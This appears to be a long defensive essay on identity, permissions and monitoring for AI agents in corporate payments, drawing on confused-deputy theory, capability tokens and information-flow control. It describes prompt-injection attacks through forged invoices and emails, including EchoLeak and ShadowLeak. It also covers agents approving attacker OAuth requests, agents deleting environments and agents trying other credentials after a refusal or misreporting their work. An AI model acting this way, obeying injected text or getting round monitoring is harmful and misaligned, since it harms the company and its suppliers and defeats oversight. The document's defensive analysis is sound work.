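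The US definitions avoid this difficulty because they don't require a motive. *Insider Threat*, a page from NCSC, the US counterintelligence centre that co-leads the NITTF with the FBI, explains that insider-threat programmes "target anomalous activities, not individuals". An analyst can therefore flag the split invoice without deciding whether the agent meant to avoid the manager. Hayete Gallot, who runs Microsoft's security business, similarly wrote that models can't be trusted, not because they are "inherently malicious" but because developers train them to attain results, which can lead them to exploit loopholes, and don't optimise them for an organisation's norms.

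This answer works less well for Martin and Mercer's own definition, because "betraying trust" is hard to understand without some idea of intention. The word may also mislead investigators. If they focus on why the agent turned against the company, they may overlook who gave it such broad permissions or who wrote an instruction it couldn't follow without breaking the rules. When Amazon's coding agent deleted a live environment, Amazon blamed the engineer's permissions. An insider-threat team would do well to check permissions first too.

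### What the programme would watch for in the payments agent

Pistillo and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which behaviour disqualifies a model from access. The accounts department could do the same for its agent, and could also list less serious signs that call for a closer look. Most of them have possible innocent explanations:

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | First response |
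|---|---|---|
| Several payments for one invoice, each within the clerk's limit | The supplier agreed to instalments | Hold the later payments and show the manager the whole invoice |
| A change of bank details, then a payment to the new account | The supplier changed banks | Hold the payment and call the supplier on a number already on file |
| A search of a mailbox with no clear link to the current invoice | The buyer discussed the price in an unrelated message | Ask the agent's sponsor to review the search |
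| Another route or credential tried after a refusal | The first tool was faulty | Suspend the agent's permission to make changes |
| A report to the clerk that doesn't match the log | The agent summarised its work badly | Have a person check the payments in the report |
| An attempt to change access rules, logs or the monitoring | None that fits this job | Stop the agent and revoke its credentials |

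The programme could catch the split invoice at the second payment. The first 4,000 euros may already have gone out, but the company owed the supplier that money anyway. The forged bank details are more urgent, because the company may never recover a payment to a thief. The company should hold the first payment to any new account until someone has called the supplier, whether the agent or a clerk entered the new details.

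## The case for a separate category of agent identity

A company that monitors its payments agent as a potential insider still has to choose a type of directory entry for it, and each existing type leaves something out. An employee's account has a manager and a leaving date but no place for a model's version. A service identity doesn't show who asked for the work, and a delegated token expires too soon to serve as a lasting record of who is responsible for the agent. Supporters of a separate category want one entry that holds all this information. They also want administrators to be able to write rules that apply to every agent and nothing else.

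### The Coalition for Secure AI's framework

The Coalition for Secure AI has a detailed plan that requires organisations to treat agents as identities distinct from both human users and traditional service accounts. In March 2026, it argued that older access systems were designed for long-lived principals that have broad roles and stay trusted for a whole session after one login. But an agent may exist for a single task, work for many users at once and behave differently after a model update.

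The plan centres on a registry, the company's authoritative list of its agents. Each entry contains the agent's identifier and version, the credentials its running copies may use, its owner's contact details, its capability and risk ratings, and its status, such as active or revoked. When the company retires an agent, it has to withdraw the agent's credentials and any rights the agent has passed to other agents.

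The owner in this plan is close to what Microsoft and others call a sponsor. Bradshaw lists the lack of a named sponsor before flat permissions and long-lived credentials when explaining what went wrong with the imagined procurement agent that changed suppliers' bank details. The sponsor needn't be the person who gives the agent its daily work. A dozen people may instruct the payments agent, but the company needs one person to call when the agent pays the wrong supplier. The record of who sponsors an agent is easy to neglect, especially after the sponsor changes jobs. A directory can help by blocking the creation of agents without a sponsor and by suspending any agent whose sponsor's account has closed.

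The coalition also separates an agent's own rights from the rights it uses on somebody's behalf. The payments agent might have its own right to read every purchase order, because it matches invoices to orders overnight when nobody is logged in. Suppose a clerk who isn't allowed to see the directors' orders asks the agent to summarise them. If the agent uses its own rights, it becomes a confused deputy and reveals the orders to the clerk. If it uses only the clerk's rights, the request fails. The software around the model should choose which set of rights to use, since an attacker might manipulate the model into picking the wrong one.

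The coalition gives an example of a rule that neither an agent nor a user could satisfy alone. A payment system accepts a payment only if the agent has the invoice-agent role, the user is an accounts-payable analyst, the amount is at most 5,000, the supplier is on an approved list and a risk score is below 70.

An agent's credentials can also carry claims, which are statements about the agent that other systems can check. Some describe its build, such as its model version, its tools and a fingerprint of its code. Others describe its current state, such as its task and surroundings. For example, a company can flag an agent as "tainted" after it handles sensitive data and block it from external services until someone clears the flag. An ordinary service account, by contrast, usually keeps the same permissions after its program reads a confidential file.

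The coalition wants companies to register and monitor every agent, but it grades the other controls by what the agent can do by itself and how much harm its access allows:

| Capability and risk | Example | Required controls |
|---|---|---|
| Low capability, low risk | Looking up frequently asked questions | A short-lived, narrow service account, with registration, basic logging and regular replacement of credentials |
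| High capability, low risk | Internal automation on limited, low-impact data | Short-lived tokens with a narrow scope, and software that looks for unusual access |
| Low capability, high risk | Read-only access to sensitive data | Attestation of the agent's environment, credentials issued for one task when the agent needs them, and strict limits on whose data it can reach |
| High capability, high risk | Financial operations, system administration, processing of personal data | Short-lived identities, delegation tokens, rules that take account of the user and the circumstances, continuous checks and human approval |

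Capability depends on an agent's level of autonomy, which ranges from 0 for fixed scripts to 5 for open-ended agents with broad authority. Agents at level 3 or above, including the coalition's invoice-processing agent, count as highly capable.

The table rightly assigns tight controls to a simple agent that can only read sensitive records, but it leaves out exposure to outsiders. Two agents can have the same capability and access, while one reads only the company's own files and the other reads invoices from anyone with an email address. The second agent is far easier to attack through prompt injection, but the table puts both in the same row.

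### Official guidance

NIST supports separate identities for agents, but it began by asking how different agents are. In NIST's concept paper of 5 February 2026, Booth and colleagues asked how AI agents differ from other software agents, and how AI agents' architectures differ from microservices, which are applications made of many small programs that call one another. They also asked whether an agent's identity should depend on particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), a conference session on what NIST learned from them.

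In August, after reading the responses, NIST wrote that companies and identity vendors agreed that agents should have their own identities, and that many vendors were already building registries. The agency followed in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in its series. The page for the wider project, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists its status as "Soliciting Comments". (SI stands for super intelligence, the page's term for AI.) NIST has published a summary of the responses and now reviews feedback continuously, without a deadline.

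The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors went further in May 2026, telling developers to build each agent as a "distinct principal" with its own keys or certificates. They said companies should keep a trusted registry, compare it periodically with the agents that are running, and refuse access to any agent or key that isn't in it. The agencies also want companies to stop agents from changing their own privileges. When one agent delegates to another, companies should set an expiry time and record the chain of grants.

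The agencies are stricter than the Coalition for Secure AI about what agents should do. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out the payments agent as designed. The coalition would allow it with the controls in the last row of the table. To follow the agencies' advice, a company could let the agent match invoices to orders and have a person enter the payments.

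Governments also still need a way to establish the identity of AI agents. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said the government had no unified system for doing this across agencies.

### The category in Microsoft's and Okta's products

Microsoft implements this category as an agent identity, which is an application entry with a sponsor added. Okta's *Securing AI Agents* (2026) divides the work of securing agents between developers and the company that runs them. Developers build in user login, a protected store for tokens, detailed limits on data and human approval for critical actions. The company then governs all its agents from a central control system.

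The two approaches are compatible, but a company that buys both may end up with two lists of agents. It would have to decide which list is authoritative before it could safely refuse every unregistered agent.

### What the identity belongs to

A registry entry called "payments-agent" could refer to several things. Suppose a vendor sells the software to a thousand companies. One company has two deployments, each with its own instructions, tools and permissions. One pays suppliers and the other reimburses employees' expenses. At the end of the month, the supplier deployment runs twenty copies at once, all on the same language model.

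Identifying agents by the software they run lets every customer find and stop the affected agents when the vendor discovers a flaw. But it is a poor basis for permissions, because the supplier and expenses deployments would share an identity and therefore have the same access.

The model version is even less suitable. The coalition allows an identity for a single model and gives the example of a fraud-detection model that several customers share. But a general language model might run the payments agent, the marketing department's chatbot and a competitor's agents. A routine update would also create a new identity, and the company would have to grant every permission again. Recording the version as a claim is better because the agent keeps its name and the company can still require a new review after an update.

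Sponsors and permissions are best assigned to the deployment, because it has a purpose and survives restarts and updates. An investigator also needs to identify each running copy. If one of the twenty copies reads an invoice with forged bank details, the company will want to know which copy it was, stop it and check everything else it did, without halting the other nineteen.

The coalition recommends an identity that lasts for the agent's whole life and a separate identity for each running copy, based on a record of the agent's code, configuration and policy. These recommendations seem to conflict unless the registry has two levels, one for the deployment and one for its copies. Spruce Systems (2026), a digital identity company, proposed a similar division in its response to NIST, between a persistent identity that belongs to an organisation and capabilities that expire quickly.

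OAuth doesn't clearly distinguish a piece of software from one running instance of it. Its client identifier names the application that asks for a token. An ordinary web application can use one identifier on all its servers without much trouble, because they run the same code and do the same things with it. Twenty copies of an agent that reads invoices also run the same code, but each has read different invoices and may act differently as a result. Two IETF working groups, on OAuth and workload identity, discussed these identifiers in a joint session in November 2026. Flanagan, who reported on the meeting, writes that the field hasn't always been precise about whether it means the software or an instance of it.

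### A subagent that lives for one minute

The OpenID Foundation told NIST that identity becomes unclear when agents start subagents. Suppose the payments agent starts a subagent to read a scanned delivery note, and the subagent finishes a minute later. If the company processes 400 invoices a night this way, the agent will start 12,000 subagents in a month, far more than any sponsor can review.

If each subagent used the payments agent's credentials, the company would have the usual problems of a shared account, and an attacker who put a prompt injection in the delivery note could use every permission the payments agent has.

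It would be better to register this kind of subagent once and have software issue an identity to each copy as it starts. Each copy would have the same sponsor as its parent, permission to read one file and an identity that expires after one minute. Its identifier would then remain only in the log. The system would have to check each copy against the registry when it first requested a credential, because periodic checks of running agents would miss nearly all the copies.

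Giving a subagent its own identity is harder if it isn't a separate program. Agent software often creates a subagent by opening another conversation with the model inside the same process. SPIFFE can identify the process but can't distinguish two conversations within it. The agent software could label them separately, but an attacker who controlled the process could use either label.

Spruce Systems would attach an agent's identity to the environment it runs in, along with its storage, computing power and network access. A subagent would then need its own environment to have an identity that other systems could trust. This takes extra time and computing power, which is probably worthwhile for a subagent that reads outsiders' documents but not for one that only adds up totals. A subagent that turned out to need more access could request it from a person or another authorised agent. The company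 wants such requests to make sense out of context, so that an approver can judge them later and an auditor can follow them.

Flanagan uses the example of a subagent to ask what information the receiving service needs, and doubts that everyone involved needs every detail. The document store may need only proof that the request comes with a valid grant for this delivery note. An auditor may later need to identify the sponsor, the parent agent and the clerk who asked for the work. The company can record those identities in its own log without sending them to the document store.

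### Whether the category is new

Almost every part of the proposed entry already exists. Companies have directories and account owners, OAuth provides delegated rights, and SPIFFE provides attested identities. Even the coalition tells companies to extend their current identity systems and warns against building a separate set of tools for agents. A sceptic could reasonably call an agent identity a better-documented service account.

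A separate category for agents has practical effects, although the sceptic is largely right about the technology. If every agent is reliably labelled, an administrator can count the agents, require a sponsor for each, forbid all of them to approve payments and keep them out of automatic staff groups like the one in the Microsoft test. Companies label contractors for similar reasons, even though contractors log in the same way employees do.

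A separate label does create disputes about what counts as an agent. Suppose a script sends each incoming email to a language model and files it under whichever heading the model returns. The model makes a choice but has no tools and takes no further steps. If registering an agent means weeks of review, the team that wrote the script will insist that it isn't an agent. A company can reduce the incentive to avoid the label by basing controls on autonomy and access, as the coalition's table does, so that little changes when a simple script becomes a simple agent.

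### Identity and authority

Reyzelman (2026) objects in *Intent, Not Identity* that the identity systems now being built for agents on the web will establish who is requesting access but not whether to grant it. David Forbes of Block Vector Technologies made a related point in a comment under NIST's August post. He argued that a system should establish the authority for each consequential action before the agent carries it out, and block the action if it can't.

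The forged request to change a supplier's bank account supports the objection, since an agent with a registry entry and a conscientious sponsor can still follow it. The coalition would accept this, because it deliberately separates who an agent is from what it may do. The objection therefore applies mainly to companies that treat registration as approval. This mistake is easy to make because "registered" and "active" look reassuring on an administrator's screen.

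Access decisions still depend partly on identity. The payment system can reject unknown agents before checking anything else, and it must recognise the payments agent to apply that agent's limit of 20,000 euros. After a theft, the company can also use identity to find every other payment that the same copy of the agent queued.

### The people behind the agents

Identifying agents can expose the people who use them. Flanagan compares a person who visits several airline websites with one who asks an agent to find a flight that accommodates a medical condition, stays within a budget and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. The website visits show an interest in flying, but the agent's instructions reveal the person's health, budget and plans. If the agent uses the same identifier at the airline, a clinic and a recruitment site, those organisations or a data broker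 could combine what each organisation knows about the person.

Some reasons for identifying agents have little to do with safety. Flanagan notes that an agent threatens some existing businesses if it compares prices and buys the best product without its user seeing an advertisement. A shop might want to recognise agents to turn them away.

A service can learn that it is dealing with an agent but not who the user is, and an agent can use a different identifier with each service. For agents that companies run, the coalition wants identifiers to have meaning only within their own organisation. However, services that see different identifiers for the same agent can't warn one another if it misbehaves. Someone also has to keep a record linking the identifiers to the user in case of a dispute. For a personal agent, the company that provides it would probably keep this record, which would be the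 most revealing one.

The payments agent raises a milder version of the problem. The bank needs proof that the company authorised a payment, but it may not need the clerk's name. The company could send a reference number with the payment and keep the name in its own log.

### The payments agent's registry entry

The company's entry for its agent might look like this:

```yaml
id: payments-agent
type: ai-agent
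status: active
sponsor: head of accounts
purpose: match invoices to orders and queue payments
capability: high
risk: high
software: payments-agent 4.2
model: version approved 2026-11-16
runs_as: spiffe://company/finance/payments-agent
own_rights:
  - read invoices
  - read purchase orders
rights_on_behalf_of_users:
  - edit supplier records
  - queue payments up to 20000 euros
subagents:
  allowed: matching-agent, document-agent
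  longest_life: 10 minutes
next_review: 2027-02-16
```

Separating the agent's own rights from those it has when working for someone affects how much harm a forged invoice can cause. If the agent reads the forgery during its overnight run, it can't change the supplier's bank account, because it isn't working for anyone and its own rights only let it read. It can prepare the next day's payments but has to wait for a clerk or the manager before queuing them. If it reads the same invoice at noon while working for the clerk, it can change the account.

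The entry describes the deployment, and each running copy adds a number of its own. When copy 17 starts a subagent to read a delivery note for the clerk, the document store records:

```
user=clerk agent=payments-agent/17 subagent=document-agent/0412
action=read_file file=delivery-note-88 result=allowed
```

If that delivery note turns out to contain a prompt injection, the security team can search for everything copy 17 did afterwards and stop that copy while the others keep working. The team can also see from the entry that it should call the head of accounts.

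## Whose authority backs an action when several parties steer the agent

A security team can use a registry entry and a good log to identify an agent, its sponsor and the clerk it was working for. But in test case B, the new bank account number came from an invoice whose author has no user account, role or token in the company's systems. Programmers faced the same problem decades before language models existed.

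### The compiler and the billing file

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls the story "nearly true" because he changed inessential details.

1. Tymshare installed a compiler, which translates programmers' code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. Customers who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output.
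2. The compiler also collected statistics in a file in SYSX. To make this possible, Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file in that directory.
3. SYSX also contained BILL, the file with the customers' billing information.
4. A customer learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the place to put the debugging output.
5. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL. The system found that the compiler had permission to write there, and the debugging output replaced the billing information.

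The customer had no right to change BILL, but the compiler did. Hardy considers several repairs and finds a problem with each. For example, the compiler could refuse to put debugging output in SYSX, but some customers might have a legitimate reason to write there. It could refuse the name BILL, but the directory held other sensitive files. Hardy locates the fault in the compiler's position, which is that it "serves two masters". It had one authority from Tymshare and another from the customer, and no way to indicate which one an action should use. Tymshare added a command for "switching hats" between the two, but some programs turned out to need more than two authorities.

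Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, use the term ambient authority for authority that a program uses without choosing which permission to apply. Such authority applies to every request the program makes, no matter who prompted it. *ACLs Don't* (2009) argues that systems based on access control lists can't make correct access decisions when more than two principals are involved, because they lose the information needed as messages pass from one program to the next.

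### One process with several masters

More parties steer the payments agent than steer the compiler. The developer, the clerk, the manager and the supplier all steer one model that acts with one set of permissions.

Hardy's compiler had separate lines of code for statistics and debugging output, so a programmer could have assigned a different authority to each, but a language model has no such separation. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls models "inherently confusable" deputies. Programmers can prevent SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a name field, by marking which part of a query is data. A model only predicts the next piece of text and doesn't enforce that distinction, so David C thinks prompt injection may never have a comparable fix.

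*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how this fault occurs in a system much like the accounts department's. A user asks an agent to summarise invoices, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without the read-only limit on its own access. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays, because it can authenticate the caller but can't detect that the request came from a message.

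Whether case B involves a confused deputy at all depends on whose rights count. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) compares the agent's rights with those of the authenticated user who started the task. Its example is an employee who asks for everyone's salaries and gets them because the agent can read the personnel database. By that test, nothing went wrong with the forged bank details, since the clerk may edit supplier records. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) instead starts from a party U that sends a request to a deputy D. D is confused if it exercises a privilege p as a consequence of the request, where:

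**p ∉ Priv(U) and p ∈ Priv(D)**

The change is legitimate if U is the clerk, but it is a textbook case of the confused deputy problem if U is the person who forged the invoice. An access system can easily apply the test to the clerk, who has an entry in the directory, but the forger has no entry.

### Test case B under each model

In case B, the clerk wants all of a supplier's outstanding invoices paid, the manager wants the one for 18,000 euros paid that day, and another contains the request to change the bank details. Suppose the agent reads that request at noon while working for the clerk, whose grant covers supplier records as well as payments:

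| Model | Does the bank-detail change pass? | Can the clerk's request use the manager's limit? | Who the log names for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| User, borrowed account | Yes | Yes, if the agent has both sessions open | `user=clerk` |
| User, own account | Yes | Yes, if the account has the manager's limit | `user=ap-agent-01` |
| Service | Yes | Yes, if the service has the manager's limit | `agent=spiffe://company/finance/payments-agent requested_by=none` |
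| Delegation | Yes | No | `user=clerk actor=payments-agent` |
| Separate category | Yes, though not in an overnight run | No | `user=clerk agent=payments-agent/17` |

The clerk's instruction also covers the 18,000-euro invoice, so an agent with a single high limit could pay it without anyone else's approval. Under delegation or a separate category for agents, the clerk's own limit of 5,000 euros applies.

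This protection fails if the agent holds the clerk's and the manager's tokens at the same time, because it may try one after the other is refused. Miller and colleagues likewise warn that a program that tries every key until the door opens can still become a confused deputy, even if it can tell the keys apart. The company should therefore run the two tasks in separate sessions and let software outside the model attach the right token to each.

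Separate sessions don't stop the forged request, because it needs only rights that the clerk has. It can also harm the manager's task. The agent changes the supplier's record in the clerk's session and later, in the manager's session, pays the 18,000 euros to the new account. The log correctly lists the manager as the user for that payment, although the manager never saw the account number. No entry in the table records the invoice that led to the change.

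### EchoLeak and what researchers have measured since

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found a flaw, which they called EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a user's emails and files. Goldman (2025) reports in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that an attacker only had to send an email with hidden instructions. Copilot could read the email, follow the instructions and retrieve sensitive internal data without the user clicking anything. It then sent the data out in a request that the attacker could observe. The attacker had no right to the data, but Copilot could access it on the user's behalf.

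Microsoft attempted a fix in April, found further problems in May and had closed the flaw by the time Aim published its findings in June. Microsoft said no customers were affected. It rated the severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). In an assessment included in the GCVE record (2025), CISA listed no exploitation but said attackers could automate the attack. EchoLeak is therefore evidence that the attack was possible in a widely used product, but it gives little indication of how often such attacks happen.

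A related attack, ShadowLeak, worked against ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. The agent sent the stolen data from the provider's servers, so the theft might not appear in the user's browser logs or their company's logs. A company that uses an agent hosted by a provider may need the provider's logs as well as its own.

Later experiments in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) come closer to the payments case. The paper examined three toolkits for building agents: LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's Agent Toolkit. All three let developers restrict which tools an agent can call, but none checks by default whether the values in a call, such as the destination account, are authorised. In a demonstration with a simulated payment system, a scripted model output contained a request to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's.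 LangChain's default software carried out the change. A checking program called ScopeGate blocked it because the account wasn't on a list the operator had approved outside the model.

Mellafe Zuvic also reports how often 27 models attempted unauthorised actions when injected text presented those actions as necessary for the user's task. The average was 60.3% for 12 cheaper models and 18.9% for 15 flagship models. Some newer models may do better, and the harness blocked any real harm. But rates varied widely even among flagships, and they also depended on how the attack was worded. Mistral Large attempted the action in about 3% of trials with a crude injection and 46% with one that seemed relevant to the task, which is the kind a competent forger would write.

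An agent may itself grant the permission that a delegation token is supposed to record. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) tested browser agents in sessions where the user was already logged in and text on a page proposed access that the task had never mentioned. In one set of 143 attack runs, the agents submitted the page's request every time. When the service checked each request against what the user's task had named, none of 70 attacks succeeded, although the agents still sent the request in all of them. The service also completed every legitimate request in the control runs. The pages, accounts and server were synthetic, so these perfect scores may not carry over to a real office. Still, a company that relies on OAuth consent should make sure that a person, not the agent, clicks the approval button.

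### A right to one object

Hardy's solution was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies one object and authorises its use. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file. A customer who wanted debugging output would hand over a capability for the output file instead of typing its name. The customer had no capability for BILL, so couldn't direct the output there. The compiler wouldn't have to inspect names or guess whose authority it was using.

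In the payments case, the manager's request could carry the right to pay one invoice, to the account already on file. The forger can put a different account number in an invoice, but that doesn't create a right to pay that account. The clerk's request could carry similar rights for the smaller invoices, but no right to edit the supplier's record.

If the clerk does grant a right to edit that record, the forged text can still steer the agent into using that right. Miller and colleagues argue that capabilities make it possible to write a deputy that nobody can confuse, if the program keeps each right together with its purpose. An ordinary program can do this with variables, but a language model can't do it reliably.

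*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) proposes keeping the tokens and keys in a wallet program separate from the model. An injected instruction can't make the model reveal a key that never enters its input, though it may still make the model ask the wallet to use the key. In the paper's example, a user gives a travel agent a $5,000 budget. The travel agent grants $1,500 of that to a flight-booking agent, which can reserve seats but can't buy tickets until the user has approved the whole trip.

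Capabilities are also hard to introduce. The company's bank and invoice store probably use access lists, and Hardy warned that systems which added capabilities to traditional mechanisms sometimes got more of the disadvantages of both than of the advantages. Somebody also has to choose the right objects for each task, which is difficult if it isn't yet clear what the agent will need.

Revocation is easier than people often assume. The company can give an agent access to a forwarder, a small program that passes requests on, instead of direct access to a record. If the company switches the forwarder off, the agent loses access, and so does every other agent that the first one shared the forwarder with. But sending every request through the forwarder adds a delay. Subramanian and Sengupta consider a similar delay, for checking that a token is still valid, usually worth accepting.

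### Tokens that any holder can narrow

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a practical token with some of these properties. Any holder of a macaroon can add restrictions, called caveats, but no holder can remove them. Macaroons depend on HMAC, a function that turns a key and a message into a short code from which nobody can work out the key.

Suppose the payment system has a secret key K and issues a macaroon to the payments agent. The agent wants to pass a more limited version to a subagent:

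```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "macaroon 7f3a")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "action = queue_payment")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "supplier = S-1042")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "amount <= 2000")
```

The payment system gives the agent the identifier, the first two caveats and the code s2. The agent adds the amount limit, uses s2 as the key to compute s3, and sends the subagent the three caveats and s3, but not s2. The subagent can add another caveat in the same way. It can't remove the amount limit, because that would require s2, which it can't compute from s3. When the subagent makes a request, the payment system recomputes the chain from K, compares the final code with the one it received, and checks every caveat. Unlike an OAuth token exchange, narrowing the macaroon doesn't require a call to the server that issued it.

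A caveat can also require fresh proof from a third party. For example, a macaroon for editing bank details might work only with a statement from the company's verification desk that somebody has phoned the supplier. Whoever writes an invoice can't produce that statement, however persuasive the invoice is.

Macaroons are still bearer tokens, so a thief can use a stolen one within its caveats. A caveat can reduce this risk by tying the token to a network address. In the basic design, only the service that issued a macaroon can verify it, because verification requires the key K, and anyone with K could rewrite the caveats. The company's bank therefore couldn't check a macaroon issued by the company's payment system. Birgisson and colleagues acknowledge that the only real advantages of macaroons over some older public-key systems are that they are faster and easier to adopt.

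Validating a token also doesn't show whether its original caveats were the right ones. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who allows an agent to send one summary to one recipient. If the software turns this into a general permission to send email, the mail service can validate the token correctly and still deliver the summary to anyone. Similarly, "pay this supplier at the account on file" could become a general permission to "queue payments".

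### Limiting what untrusted text may influence

Information-flow control tracks where data came from and restricts what it may affect. The software labels the account number on the invoice as untrusted and applies the same label to any value derived from it. A rule allows only trusted values in the bank-details field. The clerk and the agent still have the right to edit supplier records, but the change fails because the number came from an untrusted source.

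CaMeL, developed by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, separates planning from data processing. An interpreter tracks which values depend on which others and checks each tool call against the rules. Fides labels data by trustworthiness and confidentiality and tracks those labels as the agent works. Confidentiality labels address the problem in EchoLeak because they can stop a request to an outsider from carrying the contents of internal files.

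These labels also help when the forged invoice contains no instruction. Kim and colleagues distinguish prompt injection from malicious data injection, in which an attacker supplies false values, for example in a financial transaction. A forger could print the new account number where suppliers normally put their payment details. A filter that searched for suspicious commands would find none, but the number would still be labeled untrusted.

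David C recommends a simpler rule from an online discussion: when a model processes a party's text, its privileges should drop to that party's. A supplier may submit an invoice and ask for a change of bank details but can't edit the company's records, so an agent reading the invoice shouldn't be able to edit them either. Taken literally, the rule would also stop the agent from paying the invoice, because a supplier can't authorize its own payment.

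The company therefore has to accept some untrusted values, which is called endorsement. It might accept an amount if it matches the purchase order. Endorsing too little leaves the agent unable to work, while endorsing too much lets the attacker back in. Restricting the format of the values doesn't solve this. Zhou and Zhang point out that a source limited to answering "yes" or "no" can still decide whether confidential data leaves an organisation. Similarly, if the agent reads an invoice and reports only whether the supplier has confirmed the new account, a false "yes" is enough to send the payment to a thief.

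The labels come from trusted code around each tool, and a wrong label leads to a wrong decision. Strict rules can also block legitimate work or lead to more approval requests, though a system called Prudentia is designed to reduce these by taking the rules into account when it plans. An agent that has to plan before it reads any untrusted text would struggle with case A, in which it learns what to look for as it works.

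### A safer design for the payments agent

The company can combine these methods. It runs the clerk's and the manager's tasks in separate sessions. The part of the agent that reads invoices can't change anything, and the values it extracts stay labelled with their source. A payment token covers one invoice and the account on file. If an invoice asks for new bank details, the agent can submit a request but not make the change, and the log records:

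```
user=clerk agent=payments-agent/17 action=edit_bank_details supplier=S-1042
value_source=invoice-2026-3321 result=held reason=unverified_source
```

An auditor can now see that the clerk started the task and that the account number came from an invoice. The company holds all payments to that supplier until an employee has checked the request by phone. If the request is genuine, the company loses some time, and the manager's 18,000-euro payment may not go out that day.

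### What would settle the question

A useful experiment would have the same agent process several hundred invoices, some with honest and some with forged changes of bank details, for two users with different payment limits. Researchers would run it with delegation alone, then with capability tokens and then with information-flow control, against attackers who could adapt to each defence. Zhou and Zhang recommend that such tests specify what the agent is allowed to do without prescribing a plan, and that they separately count blocked attempts, completed violations and wrongly refused actions.

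Delegation alone seems unlikely to stop nearly as many forged changes as the other methods, since a forged change can pass every check that delegation makes. If delegation did stop nearly as many, naming the user and the agent would be enough, and few companies would need the extra controls. It is much harder to predict how many legitimate changes the stricter systems would refuse or send to a person. If the answer is most of them, the company might as well take away the agent's right to edit bank details and leave that job to the clerk.

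## Whether permissions can be fixed before the agent has chosen its plan

A company can bar its agent from editing bank details because it knows beforehand that this is dangerous. It is harder to decide in advance what the agent may read while it looks into an invoice that doesn't match its order. Least privilege requires knowing what the task needs, but a clerk who tells an agent to "sort out this invoice" states only a goal, and the agent works out the steps as it reads. Ibrahim and Li consider it infeasible to list every operation an agent might perform, and prefer to limit the resources it can reach.

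### Two routes to the missing 300 euros

In test case A, a supplier has invoiced 3,200 euros for a purchase order of 2,900. The agent might find the reason on a delivery note in the warehouse's stock records, or in the buyer's mailbox:

| Permission | Warehouse route | Mailbox route |
|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice | Yes | Yes |
| Read the purchase order | Yes | Yes |
| Read delivery notes | Yes | No |
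| Search the buyer's mailbox | No | Yes |
| Queue the payment | Yes | Yes |

Together, the two routes require all five permissions. They share three: reading the invoice, reading the purchase order and queueing the payment.

If the company grants the union, an agent that finds the extra items on the delivery note still has access to a mailbox it didn't need. The mailbox may contain other suppliers' bids, and any message from an outsider could carry a prompt injection. Agents also use spare permissions when nobody is attacking them. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, cites measurements in which agents took harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1%. The real union would be larger than five, because the difference might also come from a freight charge, an exchange rate or a contract clause, each recorded in a different system.

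If the company grants only the permissions that both routes need, the agent can see that the amounts differ but can't do the reading that would explain why and make the payment safe. It can still pay, because both routes end in a payment.

### How each model would set the permissions

Under the user model, the agent gets the accounts department's role. That role may well include stock records, but probably not a colleague's mailbox. If an administrator adds the mailbox for one invoice, everyone with the role can read it. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model*, a vendor's proposal, notes that companies often review employees' permissions once a quarter, but an agent may need different permissions for its next task.

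A service account has a list of permissions written before the program runs. Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, writes that companies typically give an agent every credential its role might ever need. Some developers instead list what an agent may not do, which is a poor choice for software that looks for another way when blocked. Rashidi describes a test of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub, in which 69.0% to 98.6% were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass.

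With delegation, the clerk consents to scopes when connecting the agent, perhaps months before this invoice arrives. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) objects that a scope covers a kind of operation, such as reading mail, rather than the particular operations a task implies. The clerk also probably has no right to read the buyer's mail, and so can't delegate that right to the agent. The buyer would have to grant it.

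The insider model is best suited to an agent whose steps can't be predicted. The company vets the agent, clears it for a whole class of records and monitors how it uses them, so nobody has to predict which records it will need. But the agent then has access to the mailbox from the start, and monitoring can detect a problem only after the agent has begun to search it. Creating a separate category of identity for agents doesn't remove the need to predict, since somebody still has to specify each agent's rights in its registry entry.

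Software could try to predict the permissions each task will need. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a control for coding agents that sets a ceiling on permissions for the whole task before the agent has read any project files or tool output. Hostile text in a file therefore can't raise the ceiling, and subagents get their permissions from within it. In test case A, though, the software would have to decide whether to include the mailbox before anyone had read the delivery note. Language models also predict permissions unreliably. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which frontier models left out permissions that the work required and granted unused or sensitive ones. Telling a model to be more cautious would make the omissions worse.

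### Choosing a plan with its permissions in mind

Zhou and Zhang argue that least privilege should begin when the agent chooses its plan. If their report-writing assistant has already chosen to use the outside analysis service, software that trims that plan to its minimum still grants more than the local plan needs. They describe a better search in set notation. Let Π be the plans that reach the goal at an acceptable quality, A(π) the permissions that plan π requires, and G the permissions the agent already has. The agent should look for a plan such that:

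**π ∈ Π and A(π) ⊆ G**

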